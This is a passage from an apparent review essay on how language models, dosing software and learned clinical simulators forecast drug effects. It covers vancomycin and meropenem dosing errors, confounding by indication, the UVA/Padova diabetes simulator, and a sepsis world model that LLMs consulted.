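*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* applies this worry to language models, arguing that they reproduce patterns from aggregate clinical experience without understanding the underlying disease. This is a plausible account of where a model's general knowledge comes from, but the model is not necessarily limited to giving the group's answer. A prompt can contain the patient's own measurements, and a model can recall the equations pharmacologists publish to adjust clearance for weight and kidney function, along with their estimates of how much patients still vary.

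Each set of equations describes the group of patients it was developed on, and the choice of group matters a great deal. More than 70 models of vancomycin exist for various populations. Laas and colleagues tested 20 of them on the same Estonian patients, using only patient characteristics, and the average error ranged from 26% to 120%. A language model may therefore recall a real, peer-reviewed equation and still be badly wrong for the patient.

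The researchers also trained a program to choose between equations based on kidney function and the day of treatment. In the validation group, it chose the best equation for 46.5% of patients and reduced the average error only from 30.2% to 28.4%. Finding a better-matched group helped less here than measuring the patient's own drug levels.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

Confounding by indication can make a helpful drug look harmful. For example, if doctors give a drug to most of their severely ill patients but few of their mildly ill ones, the treated patients may do worse than the untreated ones because they were sicker to begin with, even if the drug helps.

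| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. Yet overall, 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill before treatment. If the rates in the table hold for everyone, treating all 200 patients would lead to 45 deaths and treating none would lead to 60. A program trained only on the bottom row would recommend against a drug that prevents a quarter of the deaths. Ten times as many records would make its estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

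The remedy is easy here because the table lists severity, so an analyst can compare patients who are equally sick. Feng and colleagues set out the conditions for this to work in real records. One condition, sequential exchangeability, is that among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment at each moment is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. It fails when doctors act on things they don't write down, such as an impression that the patient is frail or a family's wishes. If a doctor gives more norepinephrine to a patient who looks sicker than the recorded measurements show, no analysis of those measurements can fully correct for it.

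The other condition, called positivity or overlap, is that every treatment under comparison has some chance of being given to patients with each recorded history:

P(action | history) > 0

If a hospital always starts dialysis when creatinine, a marker of kidney function, passes 3.0, its records contain no untreated patients above that level. A program can still predict how such a patient would do without dialysis, but only by extrapolating from patients with healthier kidneys.

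Treatment that changes by the hour makes both problems worse. In sepsis, the noon dose affects the one o'clock blood pressure, which affects the next dose. Simply comparing patients with equal pressures can therefore hide part of the treatment's effect.

Confounding probably affects some language models more than others. Fine-tuning a model on hospital records to predict what happened next rewards it for learning the doctors' habits. An off-the-shelf model has also been trained on text about randomized trials and physiology, which should protect it from the crudest mistakes, such as concluding that norepinephrine lowers blood pressure because patients on it have low pressures. This comparison is an inference, because although confounding provably distorts estimates from records, none of the forecasting studies above measured how much it distorts a language model's predictions for different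 doses.

### Slips and changing answers

The clearest example of an error by the model itself is the case of the two-year-old girl on meropenem in the kidney study by Hambrick and colleagues. She weighed 10 kg, and her filter's flow rate was 8,000 mL/h for a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². In one answer, Claude correctly scaled this to about 1,390 mL/h for her body surface area of 0.3 m². It also used suitable equations to calculate clearance, volume and half-life from a published model.

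Claude then recommended 320–400 mg a day as a continuous infusion, without explaining how it chose that dose. That is 32–40 mg/kg a day, less than half of the 80–120 mg/kg that the researchers took from the literature. Claude also gave the hourly rate as 13–17 mg/kg, when the correct figure is 1.3–1.7 mg/kg. Dividing 320–400 mg by 24 hours gives 13–17 mg per hour for the whole child, so Claude apparently did not divide by her weight.

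The low dose may have a similarly simple explanation. If the filter were the only thing removing the drug, 13–17 mg/h would produce a level of about 10–12 mg/L, above even the stricter target of 8 mg/L in the prompt. But the girl was still passing urine, so her own kidneys were presumably removing some of the drug too. A hurried reader would have seen several correct equations followed by a dose that was far too low. Hambrick and colleagues consider such an answer more dangerous than no answer. They judged the pharmacokinetic equations appropriate in 95% of the answers that contained any, so a sound equation is little evidence that the final dose is right.

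A chatbot's answers to the same question vary because a language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution. When a question was asked three times, giving three pairs of answers to compare, an average of 2.25 pairs matched for OpenEvidence but only 0.25 for Claude, which sometimes declined to recommend a dose. Filbry and colleagues found that when models judged the probabilities of related news events in separate conversations, their answers usually broke basic rules of probability. The stronger models rarely broke these rules within a single conversation, but a doctor who opens a new chat at each ward round loses that consistency.

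Hambrick and colleagues go further and blame the design of language models. They argue that the models match patterns in text rather than solve dosing problems with clearance equations. Their study can't establish this, because unreliable answers in three cases don't show that no language model can calculate. The reasoning models' near-exact updates suggest that some can.

Making answers consistent is also easier than making them correct. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* tested a model that had to follow a hospital's dosing protocol. In simulated cases, its recommendations were more reproducible, and refining the prompt removed many serious errors. But a protocol is a rule for a group of patients, so a model that follows it perfectly may still fail to predict how the next patient will respond.

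### Letting the model write code

If the trouble is arithmetic, a language model could write a program to do the calculation. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), using 1,100 cases that covered 55 medical calculators, such as formulas for kidney function. They gave the correct formula and patient values to two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024. Using code raised the larger version's accuracy from 83.5% to 90.5%. The smaller version gained about three percentage points, which could be chance, and another small model, Mistral-7B, did worse with code.

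Many of the remaining errors resembled those in the meropenem case. The models added unit conversions that the problem didn't need, and a computer carried them out. Recalling the formula and finding the values in the patient's notes caused more difficulty than the arithmetic. When the larger model had to do both by itself, its accuracy fell much further, to 44.7%.

Training can also help. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to write code as part of their answers, which raised the models' scores on medical calculations by 20–30 percentage points.

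Work on pharmacokinetics itself is more recent. In 2025, *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* counted only a handful of papers that had tested language models in pharmacokinetic modeling, mostly for writing code. In 2026, several groups let language models choose equations, run fitting software and revise the equations based on the results.

*A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (Tewari and Kimko, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents built at the drug company AstraZeneca. The agents were first tested on 20 datasets simulated from six possible combinations of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic equations. They identified the right combination for all 20 on the first attempt, while GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, identified 14 after nine rounds with human help. Ferrara and colleagues tested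 their program on ten other simulated pharmacokinetic datasets, and it recovered the right equations in 94% of runs. Both results show that language models can do pharmacokinetics, at least when they have the proper software.

*PKGPT (2026)* describes a similar system, based on Gemini 3.0 Flash, that had more mixed results on real data from three public datasets. For the antibiotic tobramycin, it chose the same type of model as a human expert, but it estimated one of the volumes through which the drug spreads at 149 L, while the expert estimated 13.2 L. Its results also varied between runs, and it failed to find the patient characteristics that pharmacologists know affect these drugs. A forecaster has to rely on those characteristics before the first blood test.

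Sometimes the data themselves can't determine the answer. In one of Tewari and Kimko's simulated datasets, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right equations but overestimated Emax, the drug's largest possible effect, more than a thousandfold. Such an error can arise when all the measured concentrations are far below EC50. The Emax curve is then almost a straight line,

effect ≈ (Emax / EC50) × concentration

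and multiplying both Emax and EC50 by a thousand barely changes the fit. The forecast at the current dose would be fine. At a much higher dose, it could be absurd.

For their second test, Tewari and Kimko picked 20 simulated patients whose data were hard to interpret. The agents had to estimate five quantities from the drug's concentration over time after it was given under the skin. The agents estimated all five within 10% of the true values for 14 patients, while Copilot did so for four. A version of the agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro also succeeded for 14. It estimated clearance correctly in all 20 patients, but the speed of absorption and the main volume in only 70%.

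Two different descriptions of a patient can predict the same drug concentrations. Suppose a drug injected under the skin enters the blood at a rate of 0.1 per hour, leaves it at 0.5 per hour and spreads through 10 L. If we swap the two rates and change the volume to 50 L, the concentration follows exactly the same curve. The clearance, which is the removal rate times the volume, is 5 L/h in both cases. A language model can therefore work out the clearance from blood samples, but not which description is true, however well it reasons or codes. Both descriptions give the same predictions for more injections under the skin. But if a doctor switches to a rapid 100 mg injection into a vein, the level will start at 10 mg/L under the first description and 2 mg/L under the second, so a blood sample taken straight afterwards would show which is correct.

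## What can an external simulator predict, and where does it go wrong?

The dosing software that hospitals use for antibiotics and several other drugs is one kind of simulator. In intensive care, its forecasts of a patient's vancomycin level are off by about a fifth on average, and those forecasts usually use the patient's earlier blood levels. Simulators trained on hospital records predict much more about a patient than one drug level, but there is far less evidence that they can predict what a different dose would do.

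### Dosing software

A population pharmacokinetic model describes how a drug behaves across a group of patients. It combines equations for the drug's concentration with typical values of quantities such as clearance, rules for adjusting those values to a patient's weight or kidney function, and estimates of how much patients still differ after the adjustment. For an invented drug, the part that deals with clearance might be

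clearance = 4 L/h × (kidney function / 100) × e^η

Kidney function is in mL/min, and η, which averages zero across the group, is the patient's deviation from the typical value. A new patient with a kidney function of 50 mL/min has an expected clearance of 2 L/h. Bayesian dosing software starts with that value, uses each measured drug level to estimate the patient's η, and then predicts drug levels for any dose the pharmacist enters. Most of the published experience is with vancomycin. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, 11 of which were on vancomycin.

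In *Nephrocast-V*, Ghanbari, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such software is when experts use it. They compared pharmacists using a commercial Bayesian program with their own neural network, also called Nephrocast-V, on old records from intensive care units in San Diego. Both predicted the vancomycin trough, the level just before the next dose, two days ahead. The pharmacists' predictions were off by 3.06 mg/L on average and the network's by 3.15, a difference that could easily be chance. The usual target range is only 5 mg/L wide, so an error of 3 mg/L puts a patient outside it even when the pharmacist aims for the middle.

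For 81 of the forecasts, Ghanbari and colleagues also report whether the level ended up below, within or above the patient's target range. The pharmacists predicted this correctly in 46 cases and the network in 45. Always predicting "within the range" would have been correct in 49. Levels above the range can damage the kidneys. Of the 15 that were too high, the network predicted two and the pharmacists none. This test is slightly unfair to the pharmacists, because they chose doses that they expected to keep the level within the range and would presumably have ordered less if they had foreseen a high level.

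A pharmacist reviewed ten of the network's worst predictions. In three, the patient's kidneys were failing or recovering, and in three others, the patient was paralyzed. Both conditions can skew estimates of kidney function, which the network and the dosing software base on a blood marker called creatinine. Creatinine takes two or three days to reflect a sudden kidney injury. Muscles produce it, so a patient with wasted muscles can have a low level despite poor kidney function. More computing power would not correct these misleading inputs. The study also excluded patients on dialysis, for whom dosing is especially hard.

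### Which equations?

A pharmacist also has to decide which published model to use, and the vancomycin models that Laas and colleagues compared show how much can depend on that choice. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin*, tried to avoid the choice for daptomycin, another antibiotic, by merging nine published models. They used the models to simulate 9,000 virtual patients on ten dosing schedules each. Then they trained a machine-learning program on the 90,000 resulting concentration curves and tested it on real patients at a Chinese hospital.

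The program predicts exposure, the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours. For example, a steady concentration of 20 mg/L for a day is an exposure of 480 mg·h/L. The results below are for 20 patients with infections. Error is measured as root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. The categories are exposures below 666, from 666 to 939, and above 939 mg·h/L.

| Forecaster | Error (mg·h/L) | Patients in the right category |
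|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning program | 141 | 15 of 20 |
| Best of five published models | 209 | 12 of 20 |
| Average of the five | 353 | 6 of 20 |
| Worst of the five | 618 | 3 of 20 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the program's error was 141, compared with an average of 353 for the five published models, a reduction of 60%. Compared with the best of the five, the reduction is about a third, and the group was very small. The average is still a reasonable comparison, because a doctor would not have known beforehand which model would do best. In 19 other patients, who were on a blood-filtering machine, the program's error was 197, against 218 for the one published model tested, a difference too small to mean much.

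None of these forecasts used a measured drug level, so they show how well the software predicts at the first dose, not after a blood test. The program also overestimated exposure in the infected patients by 96 mg·h/L on average, so a doctor who relied on it would tend to give too little of the drug. Because it learned only from the published equations, the program is something like a blend of mechanistic models, and its success is not evidence against them.

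### Do patients do better?

Better forecasts can help more patients reach a target drug level. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, an October 2026 review, describes a study of the antibiotic piperacillin in which Bayesian dosing raised the probability of reaching the target exposure from 55% to between 83% and 94%. But exposure is only a proxy for recovery, since a patient with an ideal drug level can still die of the infection.

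Most research measures a stand-in for the patient's outcome, not the outcome itself. In *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues (2026) found 16 studies of AI-based dosing for drugs with a narrow margin of safety. Most used old records from a single hospital, and few examined outcomes such as major bleeding or transplant rejection. Testing for a benefit takes a randomized trial like *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2023), which took place in eight Dutch hospitals and had length of stay in intensive care as its main outcome.

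### The simulator that replaced animal tests

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, models a whole bodily system instead of one drug's concentration. Its virtual patients have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin to control blood glucose. The simulator tracks glucose from the stomach through the gut into the blood and tissues, and injected insulin from under the skin into the blood and liver. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, set out its 2008 version, which has 13 changing quantities and 51 constants for each patient. The equation for glucose in the blood is, in words,

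change per minute = the body's own production + absorption from food − use that needs no insulin − loss in urine − flow into slower tissues + flow back from them

Insulin reduces the first term and makes the tissues use glucose faster. A researcher can change only the insulin dose and rerun the same meal in the same simulated patient, as with dosing software.

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas algorithms, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. These algorithms read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump. The University of Virginia reports that its researchers then received permission to test an artificial pancreas in people based on simulation evidence alone, which cut development from several years to six months. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine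 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists modified insulins and glucose sensors among the other products the acceptance covers.

The simulator replaced animal trials but not human trials, so the phrase "FDA-approved simulator" overstates what the FDA accepted. In *Diabetes Technology* (2019), Kovatchev, one of the simulator's developers, quotes the FDA as accepting it for "approximation" of how people use glucose and insulin, how sensors perform and how insulin is absorbed from under the skin. A separate review with the same title warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee that an algorithm will perform well in people. Simulation is mainly useful for testing extreme situations and discarding bad designs early.

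The FDA's acceptance also does not cover setting a real patient's dose. The agency accepted a population of 300 virtual children, adolescents and adults whose characteristics span the range found in real people. An algorithm that keeps all 300 safe has passed a useful test even if none of them matches any particular person. Forecasting one real patient's response would first require estimating that patient's constants from the available measurements.

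The equations have also had gaps. Esponera and Cinà note that the 2008 version did not reproduce the rate of dangerously low glucose seen in clinical trials, which the 2013 version addressed. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that until 2017 the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* noted in 2022 that the simulator still left out exercise. Academic researchers often use the 2008 version because it is open source, so they have tested some of their algorithms least well at low glucose, where errors are most immediately dangerous.

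### A simulator learned from sepsis records

Sepsis is hard to model with equations of this kind because it affects many organs at once. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their Clinical World Model on records. They used 20,092 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, with data from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after. A third of the patients died within 90 days. They used 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

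The 42 variables that describe each four-hour step include age, heart rate, MAP, lactate, creatinine and ventilator use. MAP is an average over the step. Laboratory results are the last available values, which may come from an earlier step.

Wu and colleagues built the five-by-five grid of treatments by converting all vasopressors to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, weighting fluids by how much they expand blood volume, and dividing each total into five levels, from none to very high, according to how common the doses were. The simulator can therefore compare a medium dose with a high one, but not 0.2 with 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute if both fall in the same level.

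A four-hour time step also leaves out most of what happens at the bedside. Norepinephrine acts within about a minute, and a nurse may change the rate many times in four hours, but the record includes only the highest rate. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in the second hour and the nurse responds with a high dose, the simulator's data show a stable patient who received a high dose and did badly.

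The network is small, with two layers. It is recurrent, which means that it processes the stay one step at a time and updates a running summary, here 128 numbers. One part of the network (a "head") uses this summary and a proposed treatment to predict, four hours ahead, whether the patient will be on a ventilator and the value of each changing variable. It gives a mean and a spread for each variable, but the language model that uses the simulator is meant to receive only the mean. A second head uses 48 hours of states and treatments to estimate the probability of death within 90 days.

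| Prediction | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | Mean absolute error | 0.316 |
| Ventilator status | AUC | 0.942 |
| Death within 90 days | AUC | 0.804 |

Wu and colleagues do not give a unit for the 0.316. The network works with normalized values, some of them log-transformed first, so the figure probably means an error of about a third of a standard deviation, averaged over the variables. If the standard deviation of MAP were 14 mmHg (an invented figure), this error would be about 4 mmHg. If lactate had a standard deviation of 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, the error would be a factor of e^(0.316 × 0.6) ≈ 1.21, or about 21%. The average does not show whether the simulator predicts blood pressure well and lactate poorly, or the reverse.

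We also can't easily tell whether 0.316 is good, because Wu and colleagues do not compare it with repeating the last value. That comparison matters more than usual here because, when a laboratory result is carried forward, the "next" value in the record is identical to the previous one, so a program that copies the previous value is exactly right. Ventilator status also changes slowly, which probably accounts for part of the 0.942.

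The simulator's AUC of 0.804 for mortality means that, about 80% of the time, it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. That ranking is useful, but it is a forecast under usual care. A program can rank patients well by identifying the sickest ones, even if it can't predict whether more fluid would have helped them.

### Good forecasts can hide wrong dose effects

The Clinical World Model was trained mainly to give a high probability to the next state in the record, with smaller terms for death, ventilation and consistent severity scores. None of these terms rewards predicting the correct difference in a patient's response to two doses. Researchers can measure the size of the resulting error with simulated patients, but not with hospital records.

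Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, measured such errors in ten virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator. They trained a recurrent neural network for each patient on 70 days in which the patient took the standard insulin dose, which is the carbohydrate in the meal divided by a personal ratio, plus a correction if glucose is high. They compared these networks with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source artificial pancreas, which has separate formulas for the effects of carbohydrate and insulin.

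They then used each forecaster to choose doses. After every meal, a program drew 50 random insulin doses, used the forecaster to predict the next four hours after each, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. The researchers could compare the forecasts with what the simulator would have produced, including for doses the patient did not receive.

| | Neural network | Loop |
|---|---|---|
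| Error at 30 minutes, usual doses (mg/dL) | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| Error at 4 hours, familiar pairs of carbohydrate and insulin | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| Error at 4 hours, unfamiliar pairs | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Time with glucose in the target range when choosing doses | 77% | 86% |

The network was much better on the usual doses but worse at controlling glucose, and it let glucose fall too low more often. Its training data contained hardly any large doses with small meals, or meals without insulin, so it had little chance to learn the separate effects of carbohydrate and insulin. When Lee and colleagues gave it only one of the two, it tended to underestimate the effect and sometimes got the direction wrong.

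The study used only ten simulated adults, and Loop may have an advantage because the simulator also runs on physiological equations. The study is still strong evidence that accuracy on recorded treatments is a poor guide to accuracy on other doses, since it measured both in the same patients. Lee and colleagues expect learned forecasters to do better than rule-based ones once they learn the separate effects of carbohydrate and insulin. They also report that a standard dataset from real patients has the same close link between the two.

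A network can learn the separate effects from a mechanistic model. Esponera and Cinà matched parts of a neural network to the quantities in the 2008 diabetes simulator. During training, they swapped the values of single quantities between virtual patients and penalized the network when its output did not change as the simulator's did. The typical error fell by about 16 mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes after a meal, by 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes, and by less at later times. The test patients were also simulated, so this shows that a network can learn the simulator's equations, along with any errors in them.

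In the sepsis records, clinicians set the vasopressor dose according to blood pressure (confounding by indication), much as the standard rule sets insulin according to carbohydrate. Wu and colleagues report no test like Lee's, and they could not have run one without simulated patients or a randomized trial.

### Rare doses and other hospitals

Even without confounding, a simulator has little data to learn from where doctors have seldom tried a treatment. Wu and colleagues set the dose levels by how common the doses were, so each level occurs fairly often overall, but it may hardly ever occur in a particular kind of patient. For example, few doctors give a very high vasopressor dose to someone whose MAP is already 90, but the network still returns a complete set of vital signs for that combination, as it does for any other.

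The predicted spread is not a reliable warning of a bad forecast either. It describes how much recorded patients varied around the forecast. When no similar patients received the proposed treatment, the network extrapolates both the mean and the spread, so the spread can be narrow where the forecast is worst. A safer simulator would also report how many similar patients had received that treatment.

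Another hospital may differ in ways that the variables don't record. Suppose doctors in Boston give a high vasopressor dose only after several liters of fluid have failed, while doctors elsewhere start the drug early. The same MAP and dose would then describe a patient in Boston who hasn't responded to fluids and a patient elsewhere who has just started treatment. The simulator uses the earlier steps of the stay, so it could learn part of this distinction, but its data might include almost no patients who got the drug early.

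Wu and colleagues used 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital, to test the treatment policy they had trained with the simulator. The test did not measure how accurate the simulator's forecasts were. Mechanistic models can also predict poorly for new groups of patients, but a pharmacologist can at least compare the model's few constants with those of the new patients, which is much harder with a network's thousands of weights.

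### Treatments that come in bundles

To ask a simulator about a different treatment, a user has to change its input, and it isn't obvious how much to change. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Clin-JEPA, another simulator learned from MIMIC-IV. Clin-JEPA takes as input a written list of each hour's treatments, down to individual machine settings, so a user can edit one item and leave the rest unchanged.

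The researchers first checked which items occur together in 945,707 patient-hours. For each item, they divided its frequency during a treatment by its overall frequency. Patients were on dialysis in 40,604 of the hours, so the highest possible ratio for dialysis is 945,707 / 40,604, or 23.29. Twenty dialysis machine settings reached this ratio, which means they never appear without dialysis. Adding one of these settings to the record of a patient who is not on dialysis creates a combination that never occurs in the data.

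A second kind of edit can make the input contradict itself. The treatment lists include a summary that expresses all vasopressors as one norepinephrine-equivalent dose. If a user raises the norepinephrine dose without updating the summary, the two doses are incompatible.

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took 1,019 moments at which a patient went on a ventilator. For each, they found another patient with a similar previous 24 hours, then copied either one or all of that patient's recorded ventilator settings into the treatment list. Copying all the settings moved Clin-JEPA's prediction by 0.049 on a relative scale, compared with 0.031 for the oxygen concentration alone. The full set had the larger effect in 71–90% of the pairs, depending on which single setting it was compared with, and a difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the edit.

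A larger predicted change is not necessarily more accurate. Clin-JEPA's prediction is a list of 4,096 numbers representing the patient's condition, so the results don't directly show changes in blood pressure or oxygen. Wang and colleagues say they have shown only that the simulator distinguishes the bundle from its parts. Their findings are best read as a warning about how to query the simulator, because a weak response to a single changed setting may come from an unnatural input rather than a weak treatment.

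The sepsis grid has a related problem because doctors who move a patient to a very high vasopressor dose often start steroids, adjust the ventilator or order other treatments at about the same time. Steroids are not among the simulator's actions, so the effect it learns for the vasopressor may include the effect of steroids. A language model that changes only the vasopressor level would then get a forecast that also reflects the other treatments.

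### When a learned simulator can be read causally

A simulator's output for another dose is an estimate of that dose's effect only under certain conditions. Two came up earlier: no unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome (sequential exchangeability), and some chance of each treatment being given (positivity). A third, called consistency, is that the label for a treatment must mean something definite. In the sepsis grid, "high vasopressor" can mean a steady infusion or a ten-minute peak, and these may have different effects. When all three conditions hold,

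average outcome if everyone with history h received treatment a = average outcome among patients with history h who did receive a

The left side is the causal question, and the right side is an ordinary average that a network can estimate from records if it has enough data and learns the average well. Researchers can check positivity, but not exchangeability, by counting patients.

A treatment plan with several steps needs more care. G-computation works forward through the steps and, at each one, averages over the states the patient might be in. In an invented example, 100 patients with the same history all receive a high vasopressor dose at noon. By four o'clock, blood pressure has recovered in some of them, and doctors lower the dose for most of those patients.

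| MAP at four o'clock | Patients | Kept on the high dose | Survivors among those kept on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 70 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Still low | 30 | 30 | 18 (60%) |

What would survival be if all 100 stayed on the high dose? Looking only at the 40 who did gives 27 / 40, or 68%. That is too low, because doctors kept the high dose mainly for the patients who were doing badly. G-computation instead weights the two survival rates by how many patients reach each state after the first dose:

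0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% = 81%

The example also shows why the conditions matter. If doctors had lowered the dose for all 70 recovered patients, the table would have no 90% figure, which is a failure of positivity. If they left the dose unchanged for ten patients because those ten looked unwell in a way that the chart doesn't mention, 90% would be too low for the other 60, and the calculation that uses it would be wrong too.

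Running a learned simulator forward under a fixed treatment plan has the same form as G-computation, with a network supplying the probabilities. G-Net, a recurrent network from 2021 that Wang and colleagues cite, uses this approach explicitly. Other methods give extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition, or train the network so that the next treatment is hard to predict from its summary of the patient. All of these methods adjust only for what is in the records.

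A simulator can also easily break g-computation by passing only the mean of each step to the next. G-computation has to follow many possible paths and average at the end, but this simulator follows only one. If a patient is equally likely to have a MAP of 55 or 75 in four hours, the mean is 65, which is the usual target. The next step then starts from a patient who needs no change in treatment, although half of such patients would be in danger. Drawing values at random from the predicted distribution avoids this, but drawing each variable separately can produce combinations that no real patient would have.

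Wu and colleagues call their simulator's outputs counterfactual, but they don't argue that these conditions hold in their data. Fan and colleagues say that before anyone uses such a simulator to compare treatments, it needs causal grounding, calibrated uncertainty over the whole predicted course, and tests in other hospitals and in new patients, as well as good forecasts. Researchers could check a simulator more directly against a randomized trial, by running it on the trial's patients under both treatments and seeing whether it reproduces the average difference the trial found. Agreement would not prove the forecasts right for each patient, but a clear disagreement would be good reason not to use the simulator to choose between those treatments.

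## What changes when a language model can consult a simulator?

Access to a simulator changes which treatments language models choose, but there is no good evidence yet that patients would do better on those treatments. In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues gave three language models access to their sepsis simulator, the Clinical World Model. With the simulator alone, the models improved on half of the paper's measures and got worse on the other half. Adding short notes from treatment guidelines made all three follow safety rules more closely. The study's estimates of how patients would fare are much harder to interpret, because they come from old records of patients whose doctors often chose different treatments than the models did, and they may depend on very few of them.

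### Propose, simulate, refine

At each four-hour step, the language model reads the patient's age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and urine output. It can then call one of two tools. "Simulation" takes up to three combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels and forecasts the patient's condition four hours later under each. The model can compare the forecasts and try other combinations for a limited number of rounds. "Prescription" commits the model to one combination and advances to the next step.

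Wu and colleagues give a sample run of SepsisAgent, a language model that they trained for this task and that uses the same two tools. The patient is a 76-year-old man with a MAP of 69.8 mmHg. The model's queries covered three amounts of fluid, all without a vasopressor.

| | MAP (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Platelets (thousand/μL) | Urine over 4 hours (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 69.8 | 2.6 | 151 | 600 |
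| Forecast, low fluid | 70.3 | 2.3 | 59 | 56 |
| Forecast, medium fluid | 80.7 | 2.8 | 220 | 1,719 |
| Forecast, very high fluid | 82.6 | 1.3 | 181 | 679 |

The model chose very high fluid because that option had the best forecast lactate and MAP. But some of the forecasts make no medical sense. A little fluid would not cut a patient's platelets by more than half in four hours, and it's hard to see why a bit more fluid would raise them by almost half.

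A possible explanation is that the simulator gave two different answers for the same patient and the same treatment. At the next step of the run, after the model prescribed very high fluid, the patient's MAP was 77.1 and his lactate 1.8, whereas the simulator had forecast 82.6 and 1.3. One of his liver enzymes was −10.7, which is impossible, so the new values presumably came from the simulator and not from a hospital chart. According to the paper, the simulator returns its average prediction, which would be identical both times, so the run probably used random draws instead.

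The two answers for very high fluid differ by 5.5 mmHg, while the forecasts for medium and very high fluid differ by only 1.9 mmHg. With one random draw per dose, a language model comparing doses can easily mistake noise for a drug effect. Averaging many runs of each dose would largely solve this, but the limit on rounds doesn't allow that many runs.

### Three models in three settings

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and o3 from OpenAI and Gemini-3-Flash from Google, all released in 2025. One episode with the simulator cost about $0.31 on Gemini-3-Flash, so to limit costs they sampled 725 episodes from the MIMIC-IV records they had set aside for testing. They tested each model alone, then with the simulator, then with the simulator plus the guideline notes. According to the notes, the model should give fluid early, start a vasopressor if MAP stays below 65 after enough fluid, and aim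 for a MAP of 65 rather than higher.

Three of the measures estimate how well patients would do under the model's treatment choices: doubly robust estimation (DR), weighted importance sampling (WIS) and weighted per-decision importance sampling (WPDIS). Higher is better on all three. The other measures compare the model's choices with fixed rules. Adherence is the percentage of choices that satisfy the guideline rules. Extreme underdosing means giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when MAP is below 55, and extreme overdosing means giving a high vasopressor dose when MAP is above 95.

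| | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Adherence (%) | Underdosing (%) | Overdosing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 6.13 | 6.59 | 10.82 | 80.59 | 0.66 | 2.18 |
| with simulator | 7.61 | 6.69 | 9.03 | 84.05 | 0.59 | 2.87 |
| with simulator and notes | 7.31 | 5.21 | 17.09 | 94.00 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 | 96.43 | 1.19 | 2.58 |
| with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 | 93.62 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
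| with simulator and notes | 4.49 | 7.78 | 12.24 | 95.16 | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| o3 alone | 8.32 | 9.17 | 20.38 | 90.55 | 0.72 | 1.57 |
| with simulator | 8.78 | 9.98 | 20.17 | 92.08 | 0.64 | 1.72 |
| with simulator and notes | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 96.91 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.76 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With the simulator alone, nine of the 18 figures improved and nine got worse. The DR score rose for GPT-4.1-mini and o3 but halved for Gemini-3-Flash, which also followed the guidelines less often and underdosed more.

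Extreme overdosing rose in all three models when the simulator let them preview the patient's blood pressure. An episode averages nearly 12 steps, so 725 episodes contain roughly 8,400 decisions. If the percentages refer to all decisions, GPT-4.1-mini made about 58 more extreme overdoses with the simulator, o3 about 13 more and Gemini-3-Flash about two more. Only GPT-4.1-mini's increase is clearly more than noise.

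The notes had a more consistent effect. Compared with the simulator alone, adding them improved all three rule-based measures in all three models. For o3, extreme overdosing fell from about 145 decisions (1.72%) to 20 (0.24%). With both aids, o3 did better on every measure than it did alone, but Gemini-3-Flash still scored lower on DR, WIS and WPDIS.

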